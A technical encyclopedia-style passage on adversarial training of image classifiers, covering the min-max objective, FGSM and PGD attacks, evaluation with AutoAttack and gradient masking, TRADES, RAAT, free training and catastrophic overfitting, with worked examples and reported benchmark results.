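# Adversarial training of classifiers with attacks optimised during training

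## How an attack becomes a training signal

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of several classes. At each training step, an attack algorithm alters the inputs, within set limits, so that the classifier does worse on them. The classifier then trains on the altered inputs. The attack is itself an optimisation, so the method runs one optimisation inside another.

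Adversarial training is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed within set limits so that the classifier gets them wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in image classifiers in 2014. They also tried training on a mixture of attacked and unmodified images, but this was impractical because each attack required a slow numerical search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with a single fast step. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced a network's error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

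### Threat models and the objective

The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an image. Without limits, the attacker could replace a cat with a dog, which would change the correct label. Most image work uses the ℓ∞ threat model, in which no pixel value may change by more than ε. Some work uses the ℓ2 threat model, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so each value can shift by about 3% of its range. Researchers choose ε small enough that the true label should stay the same. They also usually assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients.

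Clean training, meaning ordinary training on unmodified inputs, looks for weights that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and δ for the change the attacker adds. S is the set of allowed changes, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. The attack raises the same loss that training lowers, so this is a min-max problem. The inner loop holds θ fixed and searches for the δ that raises the loss most. The outer loop updates θ on the inputs the inner loop produced. In theory, if the inner maximum is close to zero for an input, no allowed change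 will fool the classifier there.

Two attacks do most of the work in the inner loop. Goodfellow's single step is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

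xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The superscript t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. PGD often starts from a random point inside the allowed set, and careful testers run it several times. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used a typical test setup of 20 steps of size 0.25ε from three random starts, counting the worst result for each image.

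After the attack, the outer loop takes an ordinary training step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked input, treating that input as a fixed training example. The step therefore does not account for how the best attack will shift once the weights change, and the next inner loop has to find the new attack. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so for FGSM the outer gradient could not capture this shift anyway.

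### A linear classifier by hand

For example, a classifier with weights w = (2, −1) scores an input by multiplying each value by the matching weight and adding the results. It predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The input x = (0.5, 0.2) belongs to class +1 and has a score of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The margin is how far the score is on the correct side of zero, which here is 0.8.

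Suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.1. The first weight is positive and the second is negative, so lowering the first coordinate or raising the second reduces the margin. The worst allowed change is (−0.1, +0.1), which moves the input to (0.4, 0.3) and reduces the margin to 0.5. The drop of 0.3 is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1). FGSM finds this change in one step because the gradient of a linear classifier has the same signs everywhere. PGD with a step size of 0.04 moves to (0.46, 0.24), then (0.42, 0.28), then overshoots to (0.38, 0.32), and the projection moves it back to (0.4, 0.3).

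Training on (0.4, 0.3) changes the weights differently from training on (0.5, 0.2). With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), and a learning rate of 1, each weight moves by the corresponding input value times a factor that grows as the margin shrinks.

| | Clean step | Attacked step |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.3) |
| Factor | 0.310 | 0.378 |
| New weights | (2.155, −0.938) | (2.151, −0.887) |
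| Sum of absolute weights | 3.093 | 3.038 |
| Margin under the new worst change | 0.581 | 0.594 |

Both the clean step and the attacked step help, but the clean step lets the weights grow more, which also helps the attacker. The attacked input is the clean one minus ε · sign(w), so the attacked step also pushes every weight towards zero. This difference is small after one step but accumulates over training. If a coordinate never exceeds ε in size, the attacker can always flip its sign, so the push towards zero outweighs the coordinate's evidence and training drives its weight to zero. The classifier ends up relying on the coordinates that an attacker of this strength cannot overturn.

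Goodfellow and colleagues derived the general formula and compared it with weight decay, which adds a penalty on the sum of absolute weights to the loss. In adversarial training the penalty sits inside the loss, subtracted from the margin, so it fades once the classifier is confidently right, whereas the weight decay penalty never does. They also showed that the damage grows with the number of coordinates while the change to each stays at ε. With weights of the same average size as here, an attack on a 28 by 28 image would lower the score by about 118 points instead of 0.3. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on attacked ones, at an ε of 0.25.

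Random noise is no substitute for the attack because it is as likely to help the score as to hurt it, and its effects mostly cancel. When the same researchers trained a network on digits with random changes of the same size, it still misclassified between 86% and 90% of FGSM images.

Theorists still test ideas on the linear case because its inner loop has an exact solution. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) starts from the same logistic loss and defines a dataset's robust margin as its ordinary margin after adding every allowed perturbed copy of each point.

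### Why the inner loop only approximates the worst case

Deep networks have no such formula. A network built from ReLUs (units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise) is piecewise linear. Within one linear region it behaves like the classifier above, but a small change to the input can switch units on or off and change the effective weights, so the most harmful direction at x may not be the most harmful a short distance away.

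An attack that follows the gradient can miss an adversarial example even with one coordinate and one ReLU. Suppose the score after a change δ is 0.5 + δ − 10 · max(0, δ − 0.02), with ε = 0.1, and the classifier is right when the score is positive. At δ = 0 the score falls as δ decreases, so FGSM moves to δ = −0.1, where the score is 0.4 and the classifier is still right. At δ = +0.1 the score is −0.2 and the classifier is wrong. PGD started at the original input never reaches that point, however many steps it takes. PGD from a uniformly random start succeeds only if it starts to the right of 0.02, which happens 40% of the time. With three random starts, the chance of success is 78%.

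Real networks have thousands of such switches, and there is no known general shortcut. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that finding the worst change within a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even an approximate answer can be hard to find. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves, for one threat model, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of about ln n of the smallest successful change in a network of n neurons, unless P = NP. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that exact checking remains hard for some networks even after random noise is added to every weight, under a standard complexity assumption.

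These theorems describe the worst case, and results in practice have been better. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD does. They added that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist where gradient methods seldom look. The conjecture makes it reasonable to use PGD to approximate the inner maximum, but it rests on experiments with particular networks. The outer problem has no guarantee either. In *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization*, Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues (2020) found no widely accepted tool for solving min-max problems of this general form.

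The classifier learns only from the attacks the inner loop finds. A harmful change that this search misses does not affect the weight update.

### Measuring robustness, and fooling the measurement

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier gets right. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share it gets right under every change in the allowed set. On the RobustBench leaderboard (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*), an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, while Mądry's adversarially trained network has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary ones. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the robust CIFAR-10 models have clean accuracies of 82–94% and robust accuracies of 27–64%,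 compared with a reference clean accuracy of 99.44% for the best ordinary models.

Those robust figures are all upper bounds. Nobody can check every allowed change to a large network, so testers run an attack and count the inputs that survive it. "Robust accuracy" in practice means accuracy under a named attack, and a weak attack flatters the model. (Certification methods approach from the other side and prove a lower bound, which is often far too low.)

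PGD can itself be a weak attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attributed this to its fixed step size and its usual loss, the cross-entropy. When a classifier is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to guide its search. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the network's decisions.

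Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that survived the ones before:

- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- The same algorithm with a loss that rescaling the outputs does not affect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
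- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

The tester sets no parameters, so cannot tune the attack badly, either deliberately or by accident. Croce and Hein retested 49 published models and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy against the first attack alone but 0.00% against the full set. Mądry's model scored only three points below its reported figure, which is good evidence that its robustness was real.

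Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead weak attacks although the network is still easy to fool. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and the other partially. They also listed symptoms of masking: a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, an attack without gradient access beats one with it, or the success rate stays below 100% even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

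A model can look much more robust than it is. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct guesses, and compared them with conventionally trained ones. Accuracy under PGD was 5% for the conventional model and 56% for the new one. But the two models scored 16.7% and 15.4% under the first component of AutoAttack, and both scored about 12% under Square Attack. The PGD test used a very large perturbation limit, so accuracies are comparable only within a test. Adversarial examples made on the conventional model also fooled the new one more than 90% of the time. The new model still had adversarial examples, but PGD found them less often.

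The outer loop of adversarial training can lower the attacked loss either by making the classifier correct throughout the allowed set or by masking, which changes the loss surface so that the inner loop's search fails. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports masking in TRADES, a variant of adversarial training whose attack maximises the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and the attacked input. Two runs on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds scored 24.4% and 28.7% under ten-step PGD, but 20.3% and 10.4% under AutoAttack. The run that scored higher under PGD was therefore about half as robust as the other. Seven of ten runs at those settings showed signs of masking.

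AutoAttack remains the standard test on RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but a model that passes it may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later method that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A good score also covers only one threat model at a time. Talluri tested several kinds of change to the input and found a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness.

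### The choices that separate the methods

The methods that follow all keep the two loops but differ in four choices. The first is the number of steps in the inner loop, which ranges from one in FGSM to several in PGD adversarial training, which takes more computing time because it attacks every input afresh. The second is whether each input gets its own attack or many inputs share one universal perturbation. The third is what carries over from one training step to the next, which may be nothing, the last perturbation, a set of learned starting points for attacks, or the weights of a second network that produces them. The fourth is what the attack maximises. If it maximises the loss that the classifier minimises, the problem is min-max. If the attack has its own objective, the problem is bilevel, and the outer loop may then have to account for how the attack responds to the classifier's weights.

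## Multi-step attacks: PGD adversarial training

Researchers usually measure other forms of adversarial training against the method that Mądry and colleagues proposed in 2017. Its inner loop runs PGD from scratch on every image at every training step.

### One training step, line by line

For a batch of images and their labels, a training step goes as follows:

1. Shift every pixel of every image by a random amount between −ε and ε.
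2. Take K PGD steps of size α from there, with the weights held fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with the original labels, and update the weights once to reduce it.

Training passes over the data many times, and on each pass PGD starts from a new random point near each image and follows a different path. Mądry and colleagues therefore saw no benefit in trying several starts within one batch. They chose K and α so that the steps add up to more than ε, which lets the attack reach the edge of the allowed set and still change direction.

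Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as clean training.

### The original designs and results

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255. They trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, and a version with layers ten times as wide. The wide version gave these accuracies:

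| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM attacks withstood FGSM but nothing stronger. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and raised accuracy under the 20-step attack by 42 points. Accuracy was higher, at 64.2%, when the attacks were made on a separately trained copy of the network.

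Width mattered more for PGD training than for clean training. With clean training, widening the network raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points, from 92.7%. With PGD training, it raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points, from 79.4%. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary because it has to separate whole boxes around the training images, not only the images themselves. After PGD training, their smallest MNIST networks assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks could learn the digits from clean images.

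For MNIST they used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on a small network with two convolutional layers. The network reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 93.2% under a 40-step attack. A stronger attack, with 100 steps and 20 random starts, reduced accuracy to 89.3%. With clean training, the same network reached 99.2% clean accuracy and 6.4% under FGSM.

The first layer of the MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters acted as thresholds, passing a pixel on only if it was bright enough, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. Mądry and colleagues then tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image.

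### Why the attack can count as a constant

The weight update treats the attacked images as constants, although different weights would have led PGD elsewhere. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image:

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The theorem requires S to be compact (closed and bounded, in the case of pixel limits). It also requires L to be differentiable in θ for every δ, with a gradient that varies continuously in both θ and δ. Let S*(θ) be the set of exact maximisers, meaning all the changes that reach the highest loss. Then the slope of φ in any direction h is

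φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* in S*(θ) of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

If there is only one maximiser δ*, φ has an ordinary gradient, ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y), which the weight update uses. A small change in the weights may shift the best attack slightly, but that shift has no first-order effect on the loss, so the update can ignore it.

For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and input (0.5, 0.2), training on the attacked input as if it were fixed gives the exact gradient of the worst-case margin. That margin is 0.5w₁ + 0.2w₂ − 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|). Its derivatives at the current weights are 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for the first weight and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for the second, which are the coordinates of the attacked input (0.4, 0.3).

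Deep networks satisfy only some of the conditions. The set S is compact, but the loss is not differentiable everywhere because ReLUs have kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will in practice never land exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem that covers losses with kinks but still needs at least one exact maximiser.

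PGD is not guaranteed to find the exact maximiser of the loss, and training on the wrong point can produce a useless update. For example, on the one-coordinate network with score 0.5 + δ − 10 · max(0, δ − 0.02), FGSM misses the failure at δ = +0.1 and moves to δ = −0.1, where the ReLU is off. The gradient for the harmful weight of −10 is zero there, so training on this attack does not change that weight.

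Mądry and colleagues argue that training can still make progress when PGD finds only a local maximum. That point is still the worst in some smaller region S′, so the theorem applies to S′ and the update makes progress against attacks there, though not necessarily against attacks elsewhere. The stronger support is empirical, as the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in their runs. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise argues that the theorem does not strictly apply but the training works in practice, at least against the kind of change used in training.

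### When several attacks are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues also claimed, as a corollary of the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any maximiser δ, unique or not, reduces the worst-case loss as long as that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed that this is false in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

Stepping against the gradient at a worst-case attack can increase the worst-case loss. In one counterexample, the model has a single weight θ, the attack δ lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser because every δ gives a loss of zero. If training uses δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and a gradient descent step with learning rate η moves the weight to −η. The worst-case loss then rises from 0 to η, for any positive learning rate.

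The original proof shows that the worst-case loss φ rises along the gradient and wrongly concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction. This inference holds where φ is smooth, but where several maximisers tie, φ can have a kink and rise in both directions, as |θ| does at zero.

The same failure occurs even when a good step exists, unlike at θ = 0, which is already the minimum of |θ|. Suppose a linear classifier has weights (1, 0), the input (0.15, 0.02) belongs to class +1, and ε = 0.1. The worst perturbation lowers the first coordinate to 0.05, which leaves a margin of 0.05. Because the second weight is zero, changes to the second coordinate don't affect the classifier's output, and PGD leaves that coordinate at its random starting value.

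If the random start raises the second coordinate by 0.1, the attacked input is (0.05, 0.12). With the logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, the update changes the weights to (1.024, 0.059). The worst-case margin falls to 0.047, because an attacker can now exploit the second coordinate. A smaller learning rate reduces this loss of margin but never turns it into a gain. About 74% of random starts lead to a harmful update here. If the start had moved the second coordinate to exactly zero, the update would have raised the margin to 0.051.

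Latorre and colleagues propose a replacement called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which generates several attacks on the same input and combines their gradients into one update. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi aims to approximate the steepest direction over all maximisers using only a few of them. It looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients, so that parts on which the attacks disagree cancel. In the example, mixing 40% of the attacked input (0.05, 0.12) with 60% of (0.05, −0.08) gives (0.05, 0), which leads to the good update.

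*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a talk by Cevher, a co-author of the DDi paper, presents evidence that ties of this kind matter because the worst attack is not usually unique. PGD runs from different starting points produced clearly different changes to the image but similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had taken the same pattern as a reason to trust PGD as an attack, but it is a problem for the weight update.

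A gradient step can reduce the worst-case margin even when the losses are not exactly equal. If the second weight in the example is 0.01 instead of 0, the worst attack is unique and the theorem gives a correct gradient. But a learning rate of 1 pushes the weight past zero to −0.029, and the worst-case margin falls from 0.0492 to 0.0477. A small enough step would have raised the margin.

DDi has had a modest practical effect. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* tested it on CIFAR-10. On networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, DDi gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. Batch normalisation is a common type of layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch. PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and current theory cannot explain why, according to the paper.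 DDi also needs several attacks per image. One attack per image therefore remains the usual practice, although the outer loop's step can make the classifier less robust even if the inner loop finds the strongest possible attack.

### What more inner steps buy

The step count K determines how closely the inner loop approaches the worst case. Mądry and colleagues found that the attack's loss rises quickly at first and levels off after a few steps, which suggests that a small K is enough.

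*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attack steps and measured how far the loss around each training image departs from a straight-line approximation. The departure was on the order of 10 with one or two steps and on the order of 0.1 with four or more. A short attack relies on the loss being nearly linear, so training with one or two steps leaves room for gradient masking. Four steps seem to be enough to prevent it, and because the resulting network is smoother, further steps improve the attack less.

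Robust accuracy still improves for a while after that. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) compares training with ten steps against training with fewer, on three CIFAR-10 networks, under a ten-step PGD test:

| Network | Clean, fewer steps | Clean, 10 steps | PGD, fewer steps | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 84.41% | 79.41% | 29.32% | 38.15% |
| Wide ResNet | 89.83% | 80.53% | 37.86% | 48.33% |
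| Plain convolutional | 86.85% | 82.10% | 26.00% | 41.35% |

The extra steps raised robust accuracy by 9 to 15 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 9 points. In the same experiments, using the raw gradient instead of its sign with ten steps on the wide ResNet improved both, to 86.04% clean and 52.19% robust accuracy, so ten sign steps may not be the best use of ten gradient computations. However, that test used only PGD, which can overestimate a model's robustness.

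*TAET* (2025) also used AutoAttack, on long-tailed data, in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Increasing the number of PGD steps in training from 5 to 10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.77% to 31.17% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.86% to 74.25%. Robust accuracy peaked at 30 steps. Each pass through the data took 54 seconds at 5 steps, 85 at 10, 208 at 30 and 270 at 40, or about 6 seconds for each extra step. The paper recommends 10 steps as a compromise.

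*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compares one-step and seven-step PGD training under the ℓ2 threat model. The one-step models did better against small perturbations, and the seven-step models did better against larger ones.

Most researchers have settled on about ten steps. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) used ten steps of 2/255 and describes this as slightly stronger than Mądry's seven. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues used the same settings in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). Their PGD-trained ResNet-18 had 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% under AutoAttack.

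### TRADES

Adding inner steps trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy as a side effect. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) designed TRADES to control this trade-off directly.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" writes a classifier's robust error as the sum of its natural error and its boundary error. The natural error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right without an attack but that some allowed change can move across the decision boundary.

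These two errors can conflict. In their example, the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can always reach the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The example proves that a conflict is possible, but it allows attacks that change the true label, and researchers normally choose ε to prevent that.

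TRADES gives each error its own term:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ in S of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's predicted probabilities for the classes. The first term is the ordinary clean loss. The second measures the gap between the predictions on the clean and attacked images, and the factor 1/λ sets its weight. Zhang and colleagues proved that the two terms together bound the robust error for two-class problems, and that no bound of this kind can be tighter across all data distributions. The version for more than two classes is a heuristic extension.

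The inner loop of TRADES differs from Mądry's in its objective and its starting point. PGD now increases the gap between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed images, without using the label. At the clean image, both the gap and its gradient are zero, so PGD would have no direction to follow. TRADES therefore starts from the clean image plus Gaussian noise of scale 0.001. The attack then takes sign steps and projects as before, and the weight update again treats the result as a constant.

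The second term needs no label, so it can also use unlabelled images. When the network misclassifies an image, however, the second term trains it to give the same wrong answer under attack, and only the first term trains it towards the right one.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of 1/λ, with ten attack steps, and tested each network with 20-step PGD. Four of the ten show the pattern:

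| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy gets worse as 1/λ grows. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 2 to 5 adds only 2.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.5. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range.

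On a wide ResNet with 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry's network. A 1,000-step attack lowered TRADES's robust accuracy only to 56.43%. TRADES also won the defence track of a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers could see only the models' predictions.

A later comparison did not reproduce that advantage of nearly ten points. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, retrained both methods on the same networks and kept the best checkpoint of each run. TRADES was 0.9 points more accurate under AutoAttack on both a ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet, but its clean accuracy was 3.3 and 2.1 points lower, respectively. Much of the original advantage may have come from differences in how the two networks were trained.

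The weight on the second term, 1/λ, also affects how often TRADES produces networks with gradient masking, which makes their accuracy under PGD misleadingly high. Li and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-100 at each of several settings. They counted a run as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under the gradient-free Square Attack. With 1/λ = 1, all ten runs showed masking at every batch size and learning rate they tried. With 1/λ = 6, at most one in ten did. With 1/λ = 3, small batches and high learning rates made masking more likely.

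The proposed explanation is that the attack widens the gap between two outputs of the same network while the training update narrows it, so the network can close the gap by making this particular attack fail. In one run with gradient masking, accuracy on attacked training images rose above accuracy on clean ones for some epochs, which should not happen if the attack works. Masking is less likely on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes. Still, a gradient-free test is most needed for the setting that preserves the most clean accuracy.

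### Robust Alignment

TRADES uses the same trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness for every image. Wang and colleagues asked whether attacking some training images lowers clean accuracy without adding any robustness. They defined boundary samples as training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual ε can cause it to misclassify. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and, for these images only, either reduced ε to a tenth or removed the attack. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy rose with a suitable attack strength. Weakening the attack on all the other images instead greatly reduced robustness.

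They attribute this to a mismatch between the input and the network's internal representation. They argue that full-strength attacks on boundary samples contain no pattern the network can learn, so training on them only makes the decision boundary more jagged. The experiment also fits a simpler explanation, that images this fragile may stay easy to flip however the network is trained, so the strength of the attacks used on them would not affect the robust score.

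Their method, RAAT, makes two changes to PGD adversarial training. It attacks boundary samples at a reduced, fixed strength, and it adds a loss term that uses two randomly altered copies of each image, such as different crops. PGD attacks both copies, and the method blends the two attacked images in some proportion. The added term trains the network so that its prediction on the blend matches its predictions on the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportion. This is meant to let the network's response change gradually as the input changes, whereas ordinary adversarial training trains the network to give the same response throughout the allowed set.

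Wang and colleagues compared RAAT with several baselines over three runs each. One of them, Cons-AT, also attacks two altered copies of each image but only trains the two predictions to agree. On CIFAR-10 the averages were:

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
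| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

RAAT matches or beats PGD training on both measures and comes close to or beats TRADES under AutoAttack, without the loss of clean accuracy. The gains are small. On the ResNet-18, RAAT leads Cons-AT by about a quarter of a point on each measure, which is no more than the variation between runs. The choice of baseline can matter more than the method. For PGD training on a ResNet-18, Gonçalves and colleagues reported 44.28% under AutoAttack, and Wang and colleagues reported 46.74%. That gap of 2.5 points is twice RAAT's improvement over PGD training.

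## Single-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

PGD training is slow because of its inner loop. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, estimated that Mądry's original seven-step CIFAR-10 recipe would take 4,966 minutes on their graphics card, almost three and a half days. Cutting the inner loop to one FGSM step leaves about two gradient computations per image. But plain FGSM training left Mądry's network with no robustness to PGD at the usual limit of 8/255. Researchers have since looked for ways to keep the single step and avoid this failure.

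### Free adversarial training

A backward pass through the network gives the gradient for the weights. Carrying the same pass one layer further, to the input, also gives the gradient for the image at almost no extra cost. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used both gradients. Their method repeats these steps m times on each batch:

1. Add the current perturbation to the images and compute both gradients in one pass.
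2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Move the perturbation by ε along the sign of the image gradient and clip it to the allowed set.

Each batch starts from the previous batch's perturbation, although that perturbation was made for different images. The attack is always slightly out of date because its gradient comes from the weights before the update. To keep total computation equal to that of clean training, the method makes m times fewer passes through the data.

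Shafahi and colleagues trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them under 20-step PGD with ten random starts:

| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 |

Free training matched seven-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time. Increasing the number of minibatch repeats, m, lowers clean accuracy, and m = 10 did worse than m = 8 on both clean and robust accuracy.

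### FGSM with a random start

Wong and colleagues noticed that free training differs from FGSM training mainly in starting each attack from a non-zero perturbation. They guessed that this was the source of its robustness. Their method, often called FGSM-RS, shifts every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, takes one sign step of size α, and clips the result to the allowed set. They compared several starts and step sizes on a small ResNet at ε = 8/255, with a 50-step PGD test:

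| Start | Step size | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Each run took about 12 minutes, partly because of half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69% robust accuracy, so single-step training still produced a somewhat less robust network. To rule out gradient masking, Wong and colleagues also computed the exact robustness of small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. It was 96.8% after FGSM-RS training and 96.7% after PGD training.

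The two runs that ended at 0.00% had been robust earlier in training, but their accuracy under PGD suddenly fell to zero. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. They preserved some of the robustness by testing a small batch with PGD during training and stopping when accuracy dropped. With early stopping, the run whose attack started from the original image reached 38.86% accuracy under PGD but only 71.14% clean accuracy.

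A random start delays the collapse but does not prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that a random start raised the largest workable ε on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. The collapse also returns with longer training. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* that the random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

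### Stronger noise and recycled starts

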